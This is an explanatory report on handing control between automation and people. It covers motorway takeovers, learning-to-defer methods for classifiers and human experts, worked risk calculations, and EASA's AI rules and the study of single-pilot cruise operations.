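The most obvious difference is that drivers have less time. The pilots of Air France 447 could safely have done almost nothing at first, but a car two metres wide, in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane and pointing one degree off course at 130 km/h, crosses the line in about 1.3 seconds. A procedure like COOL, in which the pilot breathes, observes and then decides, would take far too long after an abrupt disconnection on a motorway. It might fit quite well into a ten-second takeover request, as long as the car keeps driving itself.

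A driver is also usually alone. An airline pilot has a colleague who can read out the speed or question a decision, and both have trained for failures and passed regular tests. A passenger in a car may be asleep or not know how to drive. But most drivers still steer by hand every day, whereas airline pilots fly most of each cruise on autopilot. Taking over on a clear motorway is therefore a very familiar task for most drivers, though it could become less familiar if people start to use automation for nearly all their driving.

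Finally, a car can stop, and the sequence in Regulation 157 depends on this. If the driver doesn't respond, the system can stop the car, and the driver can then take control while it is stationary. But stopping isn't always safe. A car that can't reach the hard shoulder may stop in a lane of fast traffic with its hazard lights flashing, and the Teslas in NHTSA's first investigation repeatedly hit stationary vehicles with flashing lights.

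## When a learned model should defer to a human

Before an automated car issues a takeover request, its software has to detect that it needs the driver. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem for decades. A model receives one case, such as a chest X-ray, and either predicts the answer or leaves the case to someone else. The case doesn't change and there is no time pressure, so the best rule takes only a few lines of mathematics. But the rule depends on assumptions about the model and the human that may not hold in an abrupt handback.

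### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1970, in a paper on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and abstaining costs $c$. For an input $x$, let $p_{\max}(x)$ be the probability of the most likely class. A model that predicts should choose that class, and its expected cost is then the chance that it is wrong, $1-p_{\max}(x)$. Predicting costs no more than abstaining when

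$$1-p_{\max}(x) \le c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p_{\max}(x) \ge 1-c$$

The decision on one input doesn't change the loss on any other, so applying the rule to each input separately also minimises the total loss. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) derives the rule this way.

If $c$ is 0.2, the model should predict only when it is at least 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability above the threshold doesn't matter, since 88% and 96% lead to the same prediction. An error in the probability matters only if it puts the case on the wrong side of the threshold.

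### Coverage and selective risk

Selective prediction means letting a model abstain on the inputs where it is likely to be wrong. Two figures describe how well this works. Coverage is the share of cases on which the model predicts, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. If $g(x)$ is 1 when the model predicts and 0 when it abstains, then

$$\text{coverage} = P(g(x)=1) \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{P(\text{error and } g(x)=1)}{P(g(x)=1)}$$

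In an invented set of 1,000 cases, the model assigns its answer a 99% probability of being correct in 600 cases, 95% in 200, 80% in 150 and 60% in 50. If those probabilities are right, it makes on average 6, 10, 30 and 20 errors in the four groups.

| Cost of abstaining | Cases predicted | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 600 | 60% | 1.0% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 80% | 2.0% | 36 |
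| 0.3 | 950 | 95% | 4.8% | 61 |
| Abstaining not allowed | 1,000 | 100% | 6.6% | 66 |

Selective risk covers only the cases that the model decides itself, so a low value doesn't show how well the other cases will be handled. When the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, the model hands over 200 cases, a quarter of which it would have got wrong. If a person also finds those cases hard, the combined result may be poor even though the model makes very few errors on the cases it keeps.

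### Deferring where the human is better

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, which takes the human's errors into account. It showed that Chow's setting is the special case where the human's expected loss is the same on every input, but real experts are better at some cases than others.

One example is a model that detects melanoma. It is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass these to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. If the doctor knows an illness well, it may be better for the model to defer even when it is fairly sure.

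Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the error rate of the whole system as a joint loss:

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=0\} + \mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=1\}\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $h(x)$ the model's prediction and $m$ the human's. The rejector $r(x)$ is 1 if the case goes to the human. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that the human is right on input $x$. The loss is smallest if the model defers whenever

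$$p_{\max}(x) \le q(x)$$

Four invented cases show how this differs from Chow's rule with $c=0.2$.

| Case | Chance that the model is right | Chance that the human is right | Chow's rule | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 95% | 90% | Predict | Predict |
| Hard for both | 60% | 50% | Abstain | Predict |
| Hard for the model only | 60% | 95% | Abstain | Defer |
| The human has extra information | 90% | 99% | Predict | Defer |

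Consulting a human also takes time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) accounts for this by adding a fixed penalty to the penalty for the human's errors. With a fixed penalty of 0.1, the model should decide the last case in the table itself, because deferring would raise the chance of a correct answer by only 9 percentage points.

An abrupt autopilot disconnection most resembles a case that is hard for both the model and the human. Contradictory airspeed readings justify low confidence in the autopilot's output, but a surprised pilot may do no better with the same readings. Chow's rule would still give the pilot control, because it depends on the model's confidence and not on how well the pilot is likely to do.

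### Training the model and the rejector together

Mozannar and Sontag argue for training a classifier jointly with the rule that decides when to defer to a human. The alternative is to train the classifier and a separate model that predicts whether the human will be right, then compare their confidence. They argue that this wastes part of the classifier's limited capacity. Suppose the expert handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between classes. If the classifier trains on everything, it may fit neither group. It should concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than comparing confidence (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1).

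That result came from a setting in which the model was not trained to give the answers that the expert already got right. This could be dangerous in a vehicle, because if the driver doesn't respond, the model has to keep driving in the situations it never learned to handle.

#### A surrogate loss

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each reduce the loss slightly. The joint loss only counts errors, and a tiny change to the network usually leaves the count the same, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

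Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more class. With $K$ possible answers, the network produces $K+1$ positive outputs that add up to 1. Call them $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and $p_\perp$, where $p_\perp$ stands for deferring. The surrogate loss on one training example is

$$\ell = -\log p_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_\perp$$

If the human was wrong, only the first term of the loss remains, and the network learns to give the correct answer. If the human was right, raising either $p_y$ or $p_\perp$ reduces the loss. The outputs must add up to 1, so raising one leaves less for the other.

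Now average over many examples with the same input $x$. Let $\eta_k$ be the chance that class $k$ is correct. The average loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\log p_k \;-\; q\,\log p_\perp$$

This is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight. The weights add up to $1+q$, so

$$p_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+q} \qquad\qquad p_\perp = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

The "defer" output is largest exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the model's best guess. If two classes have chances of 70% and 30% and the human is right 80% of the time, the class outputs are about 0.39 and 0.17 and the "defer" output is about 0.44, so the model defers.

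A surrogate with this property is consistent, meaning that minimising it also minimises the original loss. The guarantee assumes that the network can represent any function, which no real network can. In *Who Should Predict?* (2023), Mozannar and other colleagues later proposed a surrogate that also finds an error-free combination of model and human if the chosen type of network can represent one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) studies the choice among several experts, each with its own cost.

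### How much deferral improved accuracy

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Crowdworkers had labelled each test image about fifty times, and the researchers simulated an average annotator by drawing from those labels. The simulated annotator was right on 95.2% of images.

| Method | Accuracy of the whole system | Coverage | Model's accuracy on the cases it kept |
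|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, with missing human labels estimated | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |
| Joint training in two steps | 96.0% | 61% | 98.1% |
| Comparing confidence | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |

The best system was about one percentage point more accurate than the human alone, but it still sent the human almost half the images. Comparing confidence was no more accurate than the human alone, but it saved the human 79% of the work, which may matter more to an employer with a backlog.

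The figures also imply that the human was right on only about 93% of the images the best system deferred, compared with 95% overall, so the deferred images were harder for the human too.

Joint training helped most when data were scarce. In another test, the simulated expert recognised five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, while comparing confidence reached 62.3%.

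The researchers also trained a model on CIFAR-10 with their own implementation of the earlier loss by Madras and colleagues, and it learned never to defer. During training, the classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring appeared to offer no benefit. Any system that estimates its need for help from data it has practically memorised can make the same mistake.

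Dividing decisions between a model and a human can also produce a larger bias than either has alone, and overall accuracy can hide it. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the tweets were divided between them by comparing confidence, the gap rose to 0.45.

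### Does being handed a case change how people decide?

The training data normally come from people who answered without a model having passed them the case. Learning to defer therefore assumes that $q(x)$ stays the same once the system is in use. Bondi and colleagues tested this with wildlife images in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021). They varied whether people saw the model's prediction and whether they were told that the model had deferred, and found that what people were told significantly changed their accuracy.

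Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied the assumption with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients and chose treatments for three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They judged three patients without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the AI withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

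The table covers only those diagnoses for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions stopped the AI from causing overtreatment but not undertreatment. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. The stall warning on Air France 447 similarly stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

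Clinicians also rated cases as slightly more difficult when the model deferred. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among those who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test that difference for significance, and the experienced group also contained more physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may have affected the results. But tiredness alone would not obviously increase missed treatments while leaving unnecessary ones unchanged.

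Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral methods tend to hand humans the kinds of cases that were rare in training. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. Three methods that each deferred about a tenth of all cases deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones.

In one study, 226 people classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not. They were right on 72% of smooth galaxies when the two types were equally common, but on only 62% when nine images in ten were smooth. People who had given the same answer many times in a row seemed to doubt it and wrongly switch to the other. This differs from airport screening, where people tend to overlook rare dangerous objects. The participants were not astronomers and never learned whether they were right, so experts with regular feedback might be less affected.

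Deferral can also help people. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, reports that Hemmer and colleagues found better performance and greater satisfaction when an AI delegated cases to people, whether or not they knew about the delegation. The effect therefore depends on the task, the message and the mix of cases, so designers need to measure human errors in the finished system. None of these experiments required someone to take over a moving machine within seconds, and $q(x)$ probably changes much more in that situation.

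### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Chow's rule is optimal only if the model's probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities have large errors, and suggested a separate threshold for each class.

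That finding concerns wrong probabilities in general, and unfamiliar inputs are a likely source of them. Suppose a simple model predicts whether a probe has iced up from the disagreement $d$, in knots, between two airspeed readings. All the numbers are invented. A common formula for such a model is

$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3\,(d-10)}}$$

The formula gives 50% at a disagreement of 10 knots and 95% at 20. If the training flights contained no disagreements above 20 knots, those two values may be quite accurate, but the formula gives more than 99.9999% at 60 knots. A disagreement that large might come from a computer fault absent from the training flights, so the model's confidence is highest where it has no data. No sensible confidence threshold would make the model abstain there, even if each class had its own.

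Image classifiers often have a related weakness, which is that their outputs add up to 1 across the classes they were trained on, leaving nothing for "none of these". Adding a "defer" output doesn't solve this, because the network learns when to use it from images of those same classes. Mozannar and Sontag's analysis assumes that training examples and later cases come from the same distribution, an assumption that edge cases violate.

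The estimate of the human's ability has the same problem. If nobody recorded how pilots handle a certain failure, the rejector has to extrapolate from other failures. People may well handle something entirely new better than a network does, but the training data can't establish that.

One remedy is a separate check on whether the input resembles the training data. The probe model could simply abstain above 20 knots. The check is much harder for camera images, which can differ from the training data in many ways. For physical dangers, the monitor in run-time assurance avoids the problem because it does not rely on the network's confidence.

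### Workload, switching costs and time

Driving, unlike reading an X-ray, takes a long series of decisions, and each choice of who has control affects the next. The usual mathematical tool for such problems is a Markov decision process. At every step the system is in some state, and a decision incurs a penalty and leads to a new state with a certain probability. The goal is to minimize the expected total penalty.

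Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, apply this to control that passes back and forth. If $d_t$ is whoever has control at step $t$, the total cost over $L$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big[\,c_{\text{env}}(s_t,a_t) + c_{\text{control}}(d_t) + c_{\text{switch}}(d_t,d_{t-1})\,\Big]$$

The first term covers what happens on the road when someone takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The second is the penalty for occupying the human or the machine, and the third is the penalty for switching between them. Suppose a human would save 0.5 units a second in heavy traffic, and switching to the human and back adds a penalty of 4 units. The switch is then worthwhile only if the traffic is likely to stay heavy for more than eight seconds. The switching penalty prevents the rapid changes of control that disrupted people in experiments on adaptive automation.

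The researchers tested their algorithm in a simulation of a three-lane road. The penalty was 10 units for hitting another car, 4 for hitting a stone and 2 for driving on grass. The machine had trained on empty roads, and the simulated humans chose lanes using noisy estimates of these penalties. Over many short trips, the algorithm learned to let the machine drive in light traffic and the human drive in heavy traffic.

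No real drivers took part. The model also assumes that a human drives just as well immediately after a switch as a minute later, though Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that people often don't. A fixed penalty for each switch can't represent a driver who is dangerous for five seconds and competent afterwards, because the model's state would have to include the time since the handback.

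*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) applies similar mathematics to robot training. It counts the effort of a person who controls the robot remotely as a penalty, but also uses each demonstration to train the robot. A handover that seems to require too much effort on its own may be worthwhile if it makes later ones unnecessary.

#### Tired experts

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) includes the human's workload in the state, adding one unit for each case that goes to the human. The human's accuracy first rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. The method, FALCON, learns which cases to defer while keeping their number within set limits.

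In one test of FALCON, the model classified images correctly 65% of the time. The simulated humans started at 70–90% accuracy, peaked at 80–100%, and could eventually fall to 40–50%. A hard image should therefore go to the human early in a session but might be better left to the model later. FALCON was more accurate than competing methods on all four image datasets, whatever share of cases went to the human.

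This result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers simulated the fatigue and gave only their own method a way to track it. It still shows how much worse a fixed rule can do if people tire in this way. But the assumptions fit cockpits poorly. In the simulation, cases that the AI handles put no load on the human, but a pilot who watches an autopilot for hours can become tired and inattentive without receiving a single case. The warm-up also depends on how many cases the person has handled, regardless of how recently.

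*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) deals with limits on long-run workload, such as staffing. According to the paper, earlier methods mostly learn who is good at what from stored data, whereas its own method learns this while assigning the work. This could suit a hospital or a content moderation team, but in an aircraft, learning by trial and error who handles which emergency best would kill people.

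Most of this research still treats the expert as fixed. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), for instance, presents the standard problem as a choice among fixed experts, each with a known fee. That is reasonable for a second opinion on an X-ray, but the chance that a driver who was reading a moment ago will respond correctly changes from one second to the next.

### A worked handback calculation

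A small calculation shows what this changes. All its numbers are invented for illustration. The system warns a person at time 0, and the person takes over $t$ seconds later. Until then, the automation keeps working but fails with a chance of $r$ in each second. The person's chance of making a serious error depends on how long they had to prepare:

$$h(t) = 0.05 + 0.45\,e^{-t/5}$$

Someone who takes over at once has a 50% chance of error. After about 20 seconds, this has fallen to just under 6%. The handback succeeds if the automation lasts until the person takes over and the person then makes no serious error, so the total chance of failure is

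$$F(t) = 1-(1-r)^t\,\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

| Seconds between warning and takeover | Total chance of failure if $r$ = 1% | Total chance of failure if $r$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 5 | 25% | 54% |
| 12 | 19% | 74% |
| 20 | 23% | 89% |
| 30 | 30% | 96% |

When the automation has a 1% chance of failing each second, an early warning helps a great deal. The chance of failure is lowest, at about 19%, when the warning comes about 12 seconds before the handover. By then the person is almost fully prepared, and waiting longer only gives the automation more time to fail.

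If the automation has a 10% chance of failing each second, no choice of handback time brings the total chance of failure much below 47%, because the automation usually fails before the person is ready. The system needs a backup controller to fly or drive until then. If it switched at time 0 to a simple backup with a 0.1% chance of failing each second, the person could take over after 20 seconds with a total chance of failure of about 8%.

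In general, waiting is worthwhile as long as the person's chance of success grows proportionally faster than the automation's chance of survival shrinks. In this example, the person's chance initially grows at a rate of 18% a second, so an immediate handback would be best only if $r$ were above roughly 16% and there were no backup.

The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every failure of the automation as an accident. How the automation fails can matter as much as how often it fails, and some automation disconnects and leaves the vehicle in a stable state. If the person could take over at that moment with the error rate $h(t)$, letting the automation continue for as long as it could would reduce the total chance of failure to about 20%, even with $r$ at 10%.

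Inagaki's analysis of rejected take-offs also compares a person's errors with a machine's as the available time changes. To apply either calculation to a real system, engineers need the human's error rate at each moment, $h(t)$. Most takeover experiments in cars measured how quickly drivers responded, which is not enough to estimate $h(t)$. Researchers would have to give people control at different times after an unexpected warning and record how often they made a serious error.

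## European rules for AI in the cockpit and the proposal for one pilot in cruise

A regulator who approves a machine-learning system for the cockpit needs to know how pilots will cope when it stops working. EASA has faced this problem in the rules it is drafting for machine learning in aviation and in a study it commissioned of a proposal to let one airline pilot fly alone in cruise while the other sleeps. The two projects overlap because new equipment would have to do the sleeping pilot's share of the monitoring, and some of that equipment would probably use machine learning.

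### Four levels of AI

EASA published a roadmap for AI in May 2023. In March 2024 it published the second issue of a concept paper with guidance on machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI, which differ in how much the system does without a person. The last column of the table shows how they apply to a handback.

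| Level | What the AI does | What the crew loses if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Probably nothing they would notice at once |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Advice |
| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight | A function they were supervising and may now have to perform |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Possibly everything, if there is a crew at all |

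A system by Kairós Aeroespacial seems to belong at Level 1. It helps crews organise information and compare options, and the company says "the pilot remains the decision-maker", according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. If the system stopped working, the aircraft would keep flying as before, but a crew that had come to rely on its comparisons might find it harder to choose a diversion airport.

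At Level 3, the person responsible may be elsewhere or absent. The system then needs to be able to finish the flight safely by itself, as Autoland can.

### Proving where a system works

A learned system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as a range of speeds, altitudes and weather. Under EASA's concept paper, an applicant must define this domain and show that testing left no safety gaps in it. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into small boxes and check the data and the model's stability in each, as *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains.

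The number of boxes grows very quickly. If engineers divide each of $d$ parameters into $k$ intervals, they get

$$N = k^d$$

boxes. Three parameters with ten intervals each make 1,000 boxes, which is manageable. Ten parameters make ten billion, and a billion recorded samples would leave at least 90% of them empty. A camera image contains far more than ten values, so engineers have to describe it by a few properties, such as brightness and visibility, and hope they have chosen the ones that matter.

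Engineers can leave out the many boxes that are physically impossible, such as an airliner cruising at 35,000 feet at 60 knots. But the aircraft's sensors can still produce those readings, and on Air France 447 a measured speed below 60 knots stopped the stall warning. The domain therefore has to describe the readings that reach the system as well as the conditions in which the aircraft can fly.

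A declared domain helps the crew only if something on board checks whether the system is still inside it. The simplest monitor compares each reading with its permitted range. It would accept the impossible combination of 60 knots at 35,000 feet, because 60 knots is normal during the take-off run and 35,000 feet is normal in cruise. A better monitor checks combinations, but it needs data on which ones are normal, so it faces the problem of the empty boxes again.

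EASA also wants authorities to ask how a maker will detect drifting data, declining performance and unexpected behaviour once a system is in service. Engineers can do some of this monitoring on the ground over months, and can retrain a model if they notice it has become less accurate since a new type of radar came into use. But a pilot needs to know within seconds that the system has received an unfamiliar input.

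### What EASA asks about the human role

EASA's summary of its framework calls for "a clear and workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery". It says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests asking applicants whether the role they expect of a person is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. These are good principles for a handback, and a manufacturer could not meet them just by including a pilot in the design and assuming that the pilot will catch the network's errors.

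The summary doesn't turn these principles into limits, such as a minimum warning time or a maximum acceptable disturbance. It also doesn't specify whether the crew must be told why a function disengaged, or what the function should do if nobody responds. A general framework could hardly set such figures, because it also has to cover maintenance software and air traffic control.

The existing rule on autopilot disconnection, 25.1329, limits the transient. But a learned function that recommends a diversion airport or watches for other aircraft could stop without moving the controls, and a limit on the transient would not help a crew that hadn't noticed it stop.

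#### The state of the rules in late 2026

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. It covers AI at Levels 1 and 2, with guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Unmanned Airspace. EASA plans a second proposal to apply this general framework to individual parts of aviation, and limits on a cockpit handback would naturally belong there.

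Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA (2026) also released a third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

Manufacturers are also waiting for a technical standard from EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), it was still a draft on 2 October, with publication planned for the end of the year. The first approvals will probably be for modest functions. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected them first in systems that warn of a runway overrun and then in traffic detection. Pilots can still fly the aircraft normally without either system.

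### One pilot awake, one asleep

European rules require two pilots on passenger jets. Long flights carry extra crew so that pilots can take turns to rest while two remain at the controls, as on Air France 447. To reduce the number of pilots needed on long-haul flights, manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which a crew of two would take turns to sleep during cruise, leaving one pilot flying. They argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that better systems, procedures and training could make up for the missing pilot. Single-pilot operations, in which one pilot would fly the whole trip, are a separate proposal.

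Airlines already allow a similar but shorter arrangement called controlled rest, in which one pilot may sleep in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and should then have 20 minutes to recover before taking control. In the EASA study's concept, the eMCO period lasted 150 minutes, from when the resting pilot left the cockpit until the end of the briefing on return.

Most of the handbacks in earlier sections gave people seconds to respond. Plans for eMCO must cover two handbacks with very different timescales. If the autopilot disconnects, the lone pilot must fly at once, without a colleague's help. The automation must also be able to keep flying if the lone pilot collapses, until a resting pilot wakes up, becomes alert and understands the situation.

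The second handback could take about 38 minutes. Suppose a monitoring system takes 90 seconds to notice that the pilot is incapacitated, the average time fellow pilots took in a 1971 simulator study. The other pilot might then need two minutes, an invented figure, to wake and reach the cockpit, and the grogginess of sleep inertia can last another 35 minutes. The automation would have to fly safely for that whole time, which is more than 200 times the ten seconds that an automated car must normally wait before it starts to stop.

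When the resting pilot returns as planned, the pilot who stayed awake briefs them. If the pilot who stayed awake is incapacitated, the aircraft would have to show the returning pilot what happened in the last two hours, which is much more than the cause of the latest alarm.

### The EASA study

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the German Aerospace Center examined the proposal for EASA. They reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots across Europe and ran two simulator experiments. Then they went through a long list of events, from a fuel leak to an unruly passenger, and asked whether one pilot could handle each as safely as two. Zon and Roelen (2025) bring the results together in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

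#### Fatigue and the return of the second pilot

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the experiment on sleep and boredom in an A320 simulator. The lone pilots found the workload comfortable but were bored throughout. In 80% of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A lone pilot may therefore be in poor condition to respond to an abrupt disconnection, even without a medical problem.

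In one scenario, an engine caught fire less than three minutes after the resting pilot had woken. The crews dealt with it as well as crews who had not been interrupted. The test was mild, because the resting pilot was already in the cockpit, the other pilot had been awake throughout, and the fire wasn't the reason for waking anyone. Few crews took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The interrupted crews also said they had trouble working as a team again afterward, though they had been given no procedure for the briefing.

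Earlier research on sleep inertia is less reassuring. Zon and Roelen take from it that impairment can last up to 35 minutes and assume that it fades exponentially. If $I_0$ is the impairment on waking, then after $t$ minutes

$$I(t) = I_0\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

For illustration, suppose that 5% of the impairment is left after 35 minutes, which makes $\tau$ about 12 minutes. Then 77% would remain after three minutes, and 18% after the 20 minutes allowed for a controlled rest. Most pilots in the second experiment found it hard to keep to a fixed waiting period, and several called it artificial, although one looks sensible on these figures. A captain who wakes to an emergency is unlikely to sit and watch for half an hour, and people judge their own sleep inertia badly.

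#### Failures, illness and missing cross-checks

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports the second experiment, which used an A350 simulator to study normal flight and failures with one pilot at the controls. When a passenger fell ill, pilots who called their colleague early had less work than those who waited. One pilot first chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only when both pilots were back in the cockpit. A complex system failure could cause a high workload, though this varied greatly between crews. The pilots thought one person could manage the recovery only if an autopilot was still available.

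That last condition is awkward because some of the failures that demand the most from a pilot also disconnect the autopilot. Zon and Roelen expect an unplanned change of speed to involve an autopilot disconnection, a fault or a wrong setting. The lone pilot would have to respond immediately, perhaps while the displays show several other effects of the same fault. They conclude that the aircraft or a procedure would need to help the pilot choose and check the right actions. They also expect procedures for startle and surprise would have to change for a lone pilot.

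A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask within that time, and Zon and Roelen doubt whether this is feasible.

Detecting incapacitation is also difficult. A colleague may notice sweating, a strange remark or an illogical input, and can ask what is wrong. Cameras can measure eyelid movements, but they may not work well with sunglasses or in poor light, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their bodies. Looking for wrong inputs doesn't help during hours of cruise when no inputs are needed. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average to be found, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

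The lone pilot must stay strapped in for the planned 150 minutes, but healthy pilots go only slightly over two hours between toilet visits. In *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) note that an urgent visit would force the resting pilot to take over. They also argue that data from today's long-haul flights, which have larger crews, can't be used to predict how boredom and in-flight sleep would affect alertness under eMCO.

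### Equivalent safety not demonstrated

Zon and Roelen conclude that eMCO currently cannot be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. The main gaps are incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia. This is a weaker claim than saying eMCO is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several systems meant to support the lone pilot, so nobody could assess how well they would work. But the burden of proof lies with those who want to remove the second pilot, and they can't meet it by relying on undisclosed systems.

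AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA accepted it needed more research and new cockpit technology before it could recommend going ahead. According to AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*, any return to the idea would depend on "smart cockpit" technology, data showing a safety benefit, and experience with the technology in ordinary two-pilot flights.

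The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, considered the idea stalled for the time being, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. Pilots said in a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* that the study validated their safety concerns but was "not a final verdict". Both pilots and manufacturers have an interest in the outcome, since pilots have jobs at stake and manufacturers have aircraft to sell. The savings may also be smaller than supporters suggest. Zon and Roelen expected little economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' duty hours, and they found no sign of plans to do that.

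### Evidence that a learned function can withdraw safely

When a manufacturer seeks approval for a learned system, EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the system. If the system does some of the second pilot's cross-checking, a lone pilot relies on it more than a crew of two does, so results that are good enough for an ordinary cockpit may not be good enough for eMCO.

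The maker would first have to show that the system notices when it has left its domain. Engineers can test this in simulation with faults and weather that they kept out of the training data. If they run $n$ independent tests without a miss, the true miss rate $p$ could still be above zero. The largest rate that would produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

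After 3,000 tests without a miss, the maker could claim with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one exit in 1,000. This holds only if the tests resemble situations in service and are independent, and 3,000 versions of the same frozen probe would not count as 3,000 independent tests. The maker would also have to report false alarms, since each one could wake a sleeping pilot unnecessarily.

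Evidence about the pilots is much harder to collect. If 20 crews all handle a withdrawal correctly, the same calculation shows only that the error rate is probably below 14%. No simulator programme is likely to include thousands of pilots who have just woken from two hours' sleep. A maker therefore can't base the safety case on a fast and correct human response, and would have to show that when the learned function stops, a simpler system keeps the aircraft stable for as long as the pilot needs, which is more than half an hour for a sleeping pilot.

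The pilot trials would still be needed to find out how long that is. They should include unannounced failures, lone pilots late in a dull night flight and pilots woken from real sleep. Researchers would need to measure pilots' understanding and errors as well as their speed. After that, airlines could use the system for some years with both pilots awake, so that a second person would be there to notice when it disengaged unexpectedly.
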